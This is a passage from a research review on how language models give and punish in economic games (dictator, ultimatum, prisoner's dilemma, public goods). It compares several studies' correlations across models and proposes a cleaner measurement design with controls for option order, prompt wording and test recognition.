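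GPT-4o shows nearly the opposite pattern. It cooperated in about 95% of games but punished only 13% of the time when its partner gave nothing back. It did, however, withdraw cooperation in a repeated public goods game without punishment. Li and Shirado placed it in groups with o1, and its contributions declined over the rounds, more steeply when the group contained more copies of o1. A test that counted withdrawal as punishment would therefore have rated GPT-4o much more retaliatory than its second-party score suggests.

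### The answer changes with the punishing game

The same split for dictator giving and the other two punishing games gives quite different results.

| Dictator giving with | All ten models | Within families | Between family averages | All models except OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | −0.29 | 0.05 | −0.84 | −0.18 |
| Second-party | 0.04 | 0.95 | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| Third-party | 0.53 | 0.71 | −0.08 | 0.78 |

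Third-party punishment correlates most strongly with giving, at 0.53 to 0.60 depending on the giving game. But seven of the ten models punished at least 95% of the time, so the correlation comes from the other three (o1, Gemini Thinking and Qwen with thinking on), which are reasoning models that rarely cooperate. Among the seven, third-party punishment correlates at −0.39 with dictator giving, 0.35 with the prisoner's dilemma and 0.15 with the public goods game, but these figures mean very little because the seven differ so little in how often they punish. A milder offence or a higher cost of punishing might have produced larger differences.

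In the ultimatum game, families that gave more in the dictator game tended to accept lower offers. The correlation between giving and the lowest acceptable offer is −0.84 across the five family averages, and still −0.79 without OpenAI. We would expect this pattern in World 3 from the first section, where givers forgive. It could also appear if some models treated the question about their lowest acceptable offer as a chance to bargain and named a high figure to get more for themselves. Five averages are too few to tell, and the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.84 runs from −0.99 to 0.16.

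The results of the giving games aren't all consistent with each other either. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its points as a dictator but cooperated only 3% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The correlation of 0.96 between the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game mostly reflects a split between five models that cooperated in most trials of both games and five that rarely cooperated in either. The average correlation of 0.69 among giving games therefore overstates how finely these games rank the models.

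Averaging over all the games avoids choosing one pair of games. With every game on the same scale, the models' average scores for giving and punishing correlate at 0.35. The 95% interval is again very wide, from about −0.36 to 0.80, so giving and punishing could be independent or strongly linked.

### What the prompts leave open

Li and Shirado used one wording for each game, so their 100 trials do not measure how much rewording the prompt would change a score. This matters most for OpenAI's low second-party scores, which account for the negative relation between families. GPT-4o punished 13% of the time in that game and 98% of the time in the third-party game. But the wrongdoer failed to give to GPT-4o in the second-party game and took points from someone else in the third-party game. GPT-4o may dislike punishing on its own behalf, or it may regard taking as worse than not giving.

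Every game prompt also said that future interaction was uncertain, to keep the models from behaving as if they were in the last round, when defecting has no later consequences. But a model that thinks it may meet its partner again has a strategic reason to punish and, even in the dictator game, to give.

In the four games with two options, Option A was always the choice to cooperate or to punish. A model that tends to pick the first option would therefore score high on both, which could raise those correlations. Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order of the options in future work. The correlation between dictator giving and second-party punishment avoids this problem because models answer the dictator game with a number.

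Other experiments suggest that the results depend heavily on the setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, but only 8.3% of the time in the repeated games that Affonso (2026) gave to 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Thinking also made little difference in Affonso's games for the slightly newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it.

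The effect of reasoning on punishment isn't settled either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The five reasoning models contributed an average of 9.5 of 20 tokens, compared with 15.4 for the four others, which agrees with Li and Shirado. But the reasoning models had a higher average ratio of punishment to reward, 0.50 against 0.15. A higher ratio could mean more punishment or just fewer rewards, so this doesn't directly contradict the fall in second-party punishment. It does suggest that models that give less don't necessarily respond more mildly to free riders.

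### The models are now old

As of December 2026, most of the models in the table are from earlier generations, and repeating the full study is no longer practical. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as retired on February 19, 2026. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1, 2026, and had said it would shut down the Thinking version in December 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o1, and OpenAI plans to remove the remaining versions of GPT-4o from its standard API on January 14, 2027. After that, it will be hard to check whether different wording would have raised the OpenAI scores that much of the result depends on.

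Newer reasoning models do not all behave like the ones in the table. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Some kept cooperating to the end, while others systematically defected in the last round. They caution that these models differ from their non-reasoning predecessors in training data, size and safety training as well as in reasoning. The same caution applies to the three pairs of separately released models in Li and Shirado's study, so reasoning alone may not explain the fall in giving and punishing.

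## What other multi-game studies of language models show

Other studies cover more models than Li and Shirado did, or newer ones. Fully testing whether generosity and retaliation vary independently requires separate scores for giving and for costly punishment, for each of many models. None of the studies below reports such a set of scores, but some publish enough figures for new calculations.

### Withdrawing cooperation from a defector

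In the largest study, by Affonso, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games and made 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three of the public goods game. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played against one another and against simple programmed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, the developers' more capable models, played only against the programmed strategies, once per setting.

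Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Models from the same developer could still differ widely, with averages from 1.5% to 53.7% for OpenAI and from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google.

To measure retaliation, Affonso recorded how often each model cooperated in the round after its partner had defected.

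| Model | Cooperates overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Most models rarely cooperated with a defector. Twenty of the 25 cooperated after fewer than 10% of defections, and Gemini 3 Flash did so after only 0.3%. Among the other five, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

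This is withdrawal of cooperation, not costly punishment, so a purely selfish model would also get a high retaliation score.

Across the 25 models, Affonso's figures give a correlation of 0.08 between overall cooperation and the rate of defecting after a defection (95% interval about −0.33 to 0.46). That looks like the human result, but a model can have a high rate either because it withdraws its cooperation or because it never offered any. GPT-5 Nano defected after 99% of its partners' defections and Claude Opus 4.6 after 95.5%, but GPT-5 Nano also defected after 97.9% of its partners' cooperative moves, so it had almost no cooperation to withdraw.

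The drop in cooperation seems a better measure of withdrawal. If a is the cooperation rate after the partner cooperated and b the rate after the partner defected, the drop is a − b. It is 88 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for GPT-5 Nano. Across the 25 models it correlates with overall cooperation at 0.91. Much of this is arithmetic, however, because overall cooperation depends on the same two rates:

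cooperation ≈ p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the share of rounds that follow a cooperative move by the partner. Since b is small for most models, overall cooperation and the drop both depend mainly on a. The same games therefore give a correlation of 0.08 or 0.91, depending on how one scores withdrawal. Neither figure shows whether generous models accept a loss to punish.

Partners' behavior also affected the cooperation scores. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the rounds that preceded its choices, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's rates of cooperation after a partner cooperated and after a partner defected imply that it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, instead of 37%, if its partners had cooperated as often as Opus's. This only partly corrects for the difference in opponents, because a cooperative model also leads strategies such as tit-for-tat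 to cooperate.

The last round comes closer to measuring generosity, because cooperating then cannot earn anything later. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated in more than half of all rounds but almost never in the last one, so their earlier cooperation may have been aimed at later payoffs. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in the last round 57% of the time. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may just not tend to reason backwards from the end of the game.

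Affonso's results also seem to support separate dispositions. Affonso reports that cooperative models did not demand less in bargaining, and calls cooperation and aggressive negotiation independent dimensions. But a model that asks for a large share isn't retaliating, because nobody has harmed it. The paper also reports that Anthropic's models, the most cooperative in the study, asked for 32% to 41% of the total in one bargaining game, while OpenAI's newest models asked for more. This suggests some link between cooperating and demanding less.

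The second result comes from a principal components analysis, the method that separated generosity from punishment in *Econographics*. Its inputs were features such as how consistently a model chose and how much its behaviour changed at the end of a game. The first component accounted for 24.8% of the variation between models and the second for 10.1%. Affonso interprets these as prosociality and strategic competence, and neither represents punishment. The analysis shows that one dimension cannot describe all of the models' behaviour, but this could be true whether or not giving and punishing are linked.

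### Offers and rejections in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is a more direct test because rejecting an offer costs the responder money. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both proposer and responder. They varied the amount at stake from $10 to $10,000, whether the opponent was a human or an AI, and whether the model played for itself or advised a human. They ran each combination at least 50 times but discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers. As responder, the model gave the lowest share it would accept.

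The paper describes three modes of play. In the selfish mode, which it names after Spock from *Star Trek*, a proposer keeps nearly everything and a responder accepts almost any offer. In the human mode, the model proposes something close to an equal split and rejects low offers. In the altruistic mode, the model gives away much more than half. The same model could switch modes depending on its role and setting. The altruistic mode appeared mainly among proposers, while most responders leaned towards the selfish mode.

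The table shows each model's average over all settings. It also shows the values that the paper's regressions imply for one setting, in which the model plays for itself against another AI with $10 at stake.

| Model | Offers, all settings | Lowest share accepted, all settings | Offers, one setting | Lowest share accepted, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
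| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 54.0% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 91.7% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 57.0% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 68.0% | 22.9% |

Across all settings, the two scores correlate at 0.89 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.99, six models). The models that offered more also demanded more, which looks like strong reciprocity. In the single setting, however, the correlation is only 0.17, mostly because Llama 3.3 70B offered 92% there but would accept 2%.

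The risk of rejection could also explain the 0.89. A proposer that expects others to demand what it would demand has to offer at least that much to avoid being rejected. Mistral 7B would reject anything below about 47%, so it has reason to offer a lot, while GPT-5 mini would accept offers close to zero and can expect others to do the same. The models' stated reasons fit this explanation. When Mistral advised a human to keep only $1 of $10, its stated reason was that this made a payout more likely. In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection. They also caution that a model's stated reasons do not reliably show how it reached its choice.

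A dictator game with the same models would help separate generosity from fear of rejection. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games with ten models. Only five offered more when the other player could reject the offer. The risk of rejection doesn't seem to have raised the other five models' offers, so we can't assume that every model's ultimatum offer is strategic. In Li and Shirado's data, dictator gifts correlated at −0.29 with the lowest acceptable offer. The models and prompts differ, so this doesn't refute the 0.89, but it does show that the figure may depend heavily on using ultimatum offers to measure giving.

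In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) combined dictator gifts with ultimatum responses. They collected 100 valid answers per role from each of four models and compared them with existing human data.

| Model | Dictator gift | Lowest offer accepted | Public goods contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | More than people | Less than people | No clear difference |
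| DeepSeek-V3 | More than people | No clear difference | More than people |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No clear difference | Less than people | No clear difference |
| Qwen2.5 7B | More than people | Less than people | Less than people |

GPT-4o gave away $50 of $100 and was willing to accept $1 every time, as expected in World 3, where givers forgive. In Li and Shirado's study, GPT-4o also gave away about half its points, but the lowest offer it accepted was 10. The gift was nearly the same under the two prompts, but the lowest acceptable offer differed by a factor of ten.

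DeepSeek-V3 also gave more than people did, but its lowest acceptable offer was similar to theirs. Generosity therefore doesn't always come with unusual tolerance of low offers. Four models are too few to usefully estimate the correlation between generosity and lowest acceptable offer, and comparing the models' averages with people's can't replace that estimate.

A low acceptance threshold is hard to interpret on its own, because accepting $1 is both the best way to earn money and the most forgiving response. GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini both accept almost any offer, but GPT-4o gives away half its money, while GPT-5 mini offers less than a tenth even when the other player could reject it. A game in which a player pays to punish has the same ambiguity, because selfish and forgiving players both save their points.

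### When a rejection isn't retaliation

A high rejection rate can be just as ambiguous. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve fairly small open-weight models in 9,115 runs of several games. In one part of the study, published in August 2026, each model responded to the same fixed set of ultimatum offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, so its rejection rate did not depend on what its opponents proposed.

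Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 7B rejected essentially every offer, including an equal split. Rejecting an equal split is not retaliation, because the offer is fair, but a study that reported only average rejection rates would rank these two models as the most retaliatory. Gemma 2 also cooperated in every round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which would make it look like a strong reciprocator.

Bin Tareaf then changed the rules so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. A responder who wants to earn as much as possible should now reject anything below 40. Someone who rejects unfair offers out of anger should also reject more, because rejecting a low offer no longer loses them points. Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, put its threshold where the new payoffs required. It was also the only model in the study trained to reason. Two models raised their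 thresholds part of the way, and two lowered them.

Qwen3 8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40. It may not have been responding to the payoffs at all, so its acceptance in the ordinary game isn't good evidence of forgiveness or self-interest. Larger and newer models may do better, as the result for the reasoning model suggests, but that is only one model.

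### Paying to punish

Bin Tareaf also ran the public goods game with groups of four agents, all controlled by the same model. Each group played ten rounds, with or without punishment, and the endowment, returns and price of punishment were the same as in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment.

In well-known human experiments, the chance to punish raises contributions. Here it lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

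The −0.84 is the correlation between spending on punishment and the change in a group's contributions once punishment is possible. Generosity is what a model gives when nobody can punish it, so the correlation is not evidence that punitive models are less generous. Suppose three models each contribute 16 points without punishment. When punishment becomes possible, their agents spend 0, 2 and 4 points per round on it, and their last-round contributions are 16, 11 and 6. The correlation between spending and the change in contributions is −1, although the three models are equally generous.

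Contributions and spending on punishment also affect each other during the game. An agent may contribute less after the others punish it, and an agent that contributes less may attract more punishment. Because each group contains four copies of the same model, any tendency to react this way compounds over the ten rounds. Comparing games with and without punishment shows how the option to punish changed each model's contributions, but the correlation between models does not show whether the spending or the fall in contributions came first.

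With no option to punish, Qwen3 8B contributed all of its points and Qwen3 14B contributed half, yet neither ever gave up points to punish group members when it could. Qwen3 14B did reject ultimatum offers below about 25 points, so it was willing to give up points to punish a proposer. Testing it in only one game with punishment would therefore have given a misleading picture of its behaviour.

Results on third-party punishment are similarly mixed. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, each playing 104 people with different backgrounds and personalities. The simulated people first rated how willing they would be to help in six situations, such as donating or volunteering. They then watched one player divide $30 with another 60 times, and could pay part of a $10 reward to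 wipe out the divider's earnings.

DeepSeek-V3 was one of the two models least willing to help, but it punished the most. Qwen2.5 7B was about as willing to help as GPT-4o, yet it rarely punished. GPT-3.5 was the most willing to help and also punished fairly often. These results show no simple relationship between helping and punishing, but five models are too few to reveal one reliably. The ratings are also a weaker measure of generosity than an actual gift, because a model gives nothing up by saying it would donate. Correlating the two scores across the 104 simulated people within each model would test whether helping and punishing vary independently across personas, with many more data points.

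### Scores that change with the prompt

All of these comparisons depend on a model's score describing the model and not just the prompt. When Wang and colleagues replaced free answers with a list of options, the average choice changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons. GPT-4o's scores in two of their games look perfectly precise because it gave the same answer 100 times, but its answers could still change with the format.

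Bin Tareaf found even larger effects from details that should not matter. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points for Qwen3 14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1 8B. The standard deviation between models, a measure of their typical distance from the average, was 36 points, so the order of the actions can affect cooperation more than the choice of model. This makes the fixed order of options in Li and Shirado's games a more serious concern, at least for models of this size.

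Bin Tareaf found significant changes in only 8 of 71 comparisons where the prompt gave the same information in a different form, but in 56 of 111 where its content changed. One content change, an instruction to reason step by step, reduced Qwen3 8B's cooperation by 99 points. This is consistent with Li and Shirado's finding that reasoning lowers cooperation.

Whom the model is deciding for also matters. In Araujo and Uhlig's regressions, Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself, but recommended offering about 20% when it advised a human. Both figures are defensible, since a good adviser should protect the client's money. But a study that mixed the two roles, or used one for giving and the other for punishing, would compare different behaviours.

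### Which studies measured both behaviours

The table lists what each study measured and what its figures imply about the correlation across models.

| Study | Models | Giving | Punishing | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | 10 | Dictator, prisoner's dilemma, public goods | Ultimatum, second-party, third-party | 0.04 for dictator gifts and second-party punishment; 0.35 for average scores |
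| Affonso | 25 | Cooperation in ten games; dictator gifts; ultimatum offers | Withdrawal of cooperation; ultimatum rejections; third-party punishment | 0.08 or 0.91 for withdrawal, depending on the score; none reported for costly punishment |
| Araujo and Uhlig | 6 | Ultimatum offers | Lowest share accepted | 0.89 over all settings; 0.17 in one setting |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 | Dictator, public goods, ultimatum offers | Lowest offer accepted | Too few models |
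| Bin Tareaf | 12 | Dictator, prisoner's dilemma, public goods, ultimatum offers | Ultimatum rejections; punishment in the public goods game | None reported; −0.84 concerns the change in contributions |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 | Stated willingness to help | Third-party punishment | Too few models |

Only Li and Shirado published both dictator gifts and second-party punishment for each model. The correlations from the other studies concern different behaviours, so they cannot simply be averaged with Li and Shirado's. For example, the correlations of 0.89 and 0.08 could both be correct if models that offer more to avoid rejection also demand more, while almost all models stop cooperating with a defector.

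Affonso's study could provide a better answer without new experiments. The 25 models also played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game. The paper and its supplement do not give rejection or punishment rates for each model, but Affonso has released the round-by-round choices. An analyst could use them to correlate each model's average dictator gift with how often it rejected low offers or paid to punish.

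That analysis would have to compare rejections of offers of the same size, because a model that received lower offers would have more reason to reject them. It would also have to account for the strategic value of punishing in multi-round games. Even then, the results would describe models from early 2026 and before. None of the studies in the table includes a model released since the middle of that year.

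## Measuring generosity and retaliation in a language model

Newly designed games can avoid many of the ambiguities in the studies above. The aim is to give each model one score for generosity and one for retaliation, with as little influence from other factors as possible.

Each score needs at least three games. With one giving game and one punishing game, a correlation near zero could mean that the behaviours are separate, or that any two games give different results. Three games of each kind produce three correlations among the giving games, three among the punishing games and nine between the two kinds, so the experimenter can check whether games of the same kind correlate with each other. A quirk of one game is also less likely to determine the result.

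### Games in which neither act can pay

Repeated play gives even a selfish player reasons to give and to punish, so the core games should be one-shot, with an anonymous partner who cannot respond. The prompt should state that the players will not meet again and that nobody else will learn of the choice. A selfish player then gives nothing and punishes nobody, so any gift or punishment needs an explanation other than self-interest.

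The last round of a repeated game is a poor measure of generosity. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a repeated public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but they did not cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt pointed out that it was the last. They seem to have responded to the type of game rather than to which round they were in. A model that contributes a lot in the last round may therefore only have overlooked that the game was ending.

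### What else affects each measure

The risk of rejection affects ultimatum offers differently across models. Polachek and colleagues compared models at stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, with 150 queries per condition. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave as dictators: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

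DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as a dictator. As a proposer, it most often offered a single rupee but frequently offered more, and its reasoning addressed how little it could offer without being rejected. Its larger offers are therefore weak evidence of generosity. The other five models gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers, which the risk of rejection cannot explain. Because the gap between offers and gifts differs across models in both size and direction, no standard correction can estimate gifts from offers, and the generosity score should leave offers out.

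A model's contribution to a public good depends on its prediction of what others will contribute. The experimenter can remove this influence by stating what the others have already contributed.

Defecting after a defection may be simple self-interest. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, published reasoning by Qwen3-8B from a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, the two choices earn on average:

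cooperate: 3p

defect: 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

Defecting earns p + 1 more than cooperating whatever p is, so the model defected. This calculation ignores later rounds, but it doesn't depend on any wish to retaliate. When Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total, the difference between Qwen's cooperation with generous opponents and with exploitative ones rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder was about the model's own earnings, but it changed a score meant to measure reciprocity. Withdrawal of cooperation is still worth recording, but it shouldn't count toward a score for costly punishment.

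Rejecting an ultimatum offer also equalises payoffs. A responder offered 20 of 100 points can accept, which leaves the proposer with 80, or reject, which leaves both with nothing. Someone who dislikes having less than the other player might reject that split even if a random draw had produced it. The experimenter should therefore include a version in which chance sets the same split. A model that rejects both versions equally often is reacting to the inequality, not retaliating.

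Another check, which Weber and colleagues used with people, is to make each point spent on punishment remove only one point from the target. This leaves the gap between the two unchanged, so a wish to narrow it cannot explain the punishment.

The hardest influence to remove is the weight a model puts on its own payoff, because a higher weight reduces both giving and punishing. Call this weight m. A model gives up c points for an act if the value it places on the act's effect exceeds m × c. Suppose two models both value a certain gift at 10 and a certain punishment at 10, and each act requires giving up 6 points. The first model has m = 1, so it counts the loss as 6 and does both. The second has m = 2, so it counts the loss as 12 and does neither. Giving and punishing would therefore correlate strongly across many models that differ in m but not in how much they value helping or hurting.

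Charging several prices, including zero, helps to detect this. When the price is zero, m × c is zero for every model, so differences in m have no effect. If giving and punishing correlate when they cost something but not when they are free, a shared concern for earnings is a likely explanation. The free versions are only a check and don't count toward either score.

### Reciprocity and persistence

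In repeated games, researchers often measure reciprocity by how a model responds to the previous round. But a model can also tend to repeat its own last move, and some common measures don't separate this tendency from reciprocity. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out one such error in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*.

Let p_CD be the probability that a model cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. The model's own move comes first, and p_CC, p_DC and p_DD follow the same pattern. Reciprocity R is the average effect of the partner's last move, and persistence P is the average effect of the model's own:

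R = ½[(p_CC − p_CD) + (p_DC − p_DD)]

P = ½[(p_CC − p_DC) + (p_CD − p_DD)]

A tempting shortcut is to look only at rounds in which the two players chose differently. A reciprocator should cooperate after p_DC rounds, when its partner was kind, and defect after p_CD rounds, when its partner was not. But if we subtract P from R, the terms p_CC and p_DD cancel:

R − P = p_DC − p_CD

The shortcut therefore measures reciprocity minus persistence. Comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection has the opposite fault, because adding R and P gives:

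R + P = p_CC − p_DD

Two invented models show how far these measures can mislead.

| | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | R | P | p_DC − p_CD | p_CC − p_DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats itself | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Copies its partner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first model reciprocates a little, but the shortcut makes it seem to reward defection. The last column makes the same model look as reciprocal as one that closely copies its partner.

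The problem is just as large in real data. Han and colleagues had each of five models play ten rounds against copies of itself. The last column below is calculated from their estimates of R and P.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Shortcut (R − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 | −0.40 |
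| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.84 |

The shortcut is negative for all five, although four of them did cooperate more after their partner had cooperated.

Jung and colleagues use p_CC − p_CD, which removes the effect of persistence by comparing only rounds that follow the model's own cooperation. But a player following a rule other than reciprocity can also score high on this measure. For example, a player that repeats its move after a good result and switches after a bad one gets the highest possible score, because it cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after being exploited. Its reciprocity R is zero, however, because it also defects after exploiting a cooperator and cooperates after mutual defection.

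Even P can be misleading when an analyst pools different prompts. In Han and colleagues' games, half the players were told to be cooperative and half to be selfish. Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish, the reverse of what one would expect. If it had cooperated at those rates regardless of the previous round, pooling the games would still give a persistence of about 0.54, because a past cooperative move is evidence of which instruction the model probably had.

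In a better design, the experimenter describes an invented previous round and asks the model for one choice. The instructions stay the same, and all four combinations of previous moves appear equally often. Teo used a similar method, telling agents the others' average contribution and recording their responses. Inventing the history gives a clean estimate of R, but R still measures withdrawal of cooperation.

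### Controls in the prompt

The options need neutral labels such as "Option J" and "remove points", since "punish" or "act fairly" suggests an answer. A cover story can do more harm than a label, because a model that misunderstands the story can get a score with the wrong sign. Han and colleagues described the prisoner's dilemma as a criminal interrogation, and both Grok and Qwen cooperated more when told to be selfish. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the story doesn't make clear whether "cooperative" means helping the other prisoner or the interrogators.

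Each option should come first in half the prompts, with its letter assigned independently of its position, to cancel the order effects that Bin Tareaf found. Each choice should be made in a new conversation, because a model that has just described itself as generous may avoid punishing to stay consistent with that description.

The system prompt, which sets a model's general instructions, should be short and the same for every game. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested eight models in a dictator game with different system prompts. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models, but a longer one from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous.

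Questions about feelings should not come before the choice. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had four models watch one player divide 30 points with another. The models then decided whether to pay to wipe out the divider's earnings. Asking them to rate their emotions first made them punish more, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people.

**Comprehension questions**, such as how many points each player would have after a given act, help check that a model's choice reflects the payoffs. They belong in a separate conversation, because working out payoffs may itself change the choice. If a model often answers them wrong, its score for that game should count as missing, not as zero. GPT-3.5 may have misunderstood the payoffs in Liu and colleagues' experiment, since it punished more often when it had to give up more to do so.

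Refusals and unreadable answers also need their own category. Han and colleagues asked again up to twice, then recorded a defection if they still had no usable answer. This happened in at most about 2% of decisions, so it had little effect in their study. But some models may refuse to harm another player far more often, and counting those refusals as choices would then create differences between models.

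Every test that lets a model punish a wrongdoer should also let it punish cooperators. Otherwise, a model that removes points whenever the prompt mentions the option looks retaliatory. The comparison also reveals antisocial punishment, which deserves a separate score.

**Disguised games** help to detect remembered answers. The dictator and ultimatum games appear in many textbooks, so a model may repeat the usual result. Bin Tareaf's study includes four versions of each game: the familiar one, one with a new story and the same payoffs, one with a new story and new numbers, and one in which the familiar behaviour is no longer advantageous. In the last version of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating always earns more. In a disguised dictator game, a depot might divide fuel vouchers between itself and another depot. If a model gives half in the textbook version and little in the disguised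 one, its gift in the textbook version is partly a recalled answer.

Signs that a model recognises a test also matter because recognising it may lead the model to give more and punish less. If so, and if some models recognise tests more often than others, that difference alone would produce a negative correlation between giving and punishing, as in World 3, where more generous models punish less.

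Bin Tareaf asks each model, outside the game, whether it can name the experiment from its instructions. He also runs a version that names the experiment in the prompt. Comparing scores with and without the name gives a rough idea of how much recognition could affect them. Experimenters can also search a model's reasoning for words such as "experiment" or "dictator game".

A model's reasoning can also reveal its motives. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) scored actions, reasoning and messages separately in 24 games and found that models sometimes cooperated while reasoning opportunistically. Reasoning can therefore help interpret a score, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

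### Leaving room for differences

A game can't measure differences in generosity between models that all split the money the same way. Most of Einwiller and colleagues' models usually split it equally, and their DeepSeek and Claude models hardly ever did anything else. Punishment has the same problem, but at the high end of the scale. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, punishment jumped as soon as a split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high up to 20–10, so a milder offence would not have separated these models from one another. The cost of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people.

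If every model has the same score, the correlation is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) reports a correlation of zero when a model's choices do not vary. In a study of whether two behaviours are separate, this convention would make a failed measurement look like evidence that they are, so such a correlation should count as missing.

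Several changes can spread the scores out:

- **Unequal starting points.** If the recipient already has 40 points and the dictator 100, equal final payoffs require a gift of 30. A habit of giving half no longer coincides with an equal outcome.
- **A range of prices.** A model that always pays 6 points to punish may stop at 15 or 30, and the price at which it stops is more informative than a yes or no.
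- **Graded choices.** Letting the model choose how many points to remove separates mild punishers from harsh ones. Even so, some models may use only the extremes. In 39.5% of the games that Han and colleagues collected, a player either always cooperated or never did, about twice the share expected if all cooperation rates were equally common.

The experimenter can use a pilot with a few models outside the main study to choose the prices. The choice should depend on how much the scores vary and never on how giving correlates with punishing, since choosing prices by that correlation would predetermine the result.

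### Why 100 repeats do not show reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if the experimenter measured again. For a language model, measuring again has to include rewording the prompt. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) reports that estimates from games improve little after 10 to 20 runs, so many repeats of one prompt add little.

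When Han and colleagues reran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite under four of the same conditions, its cooperation rate changed by at most 4 percentage points, but it varied by 19 points when they multiplied every payoff by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Across the same changes in payoffs, Grok's rate varied from 27% to 91%.

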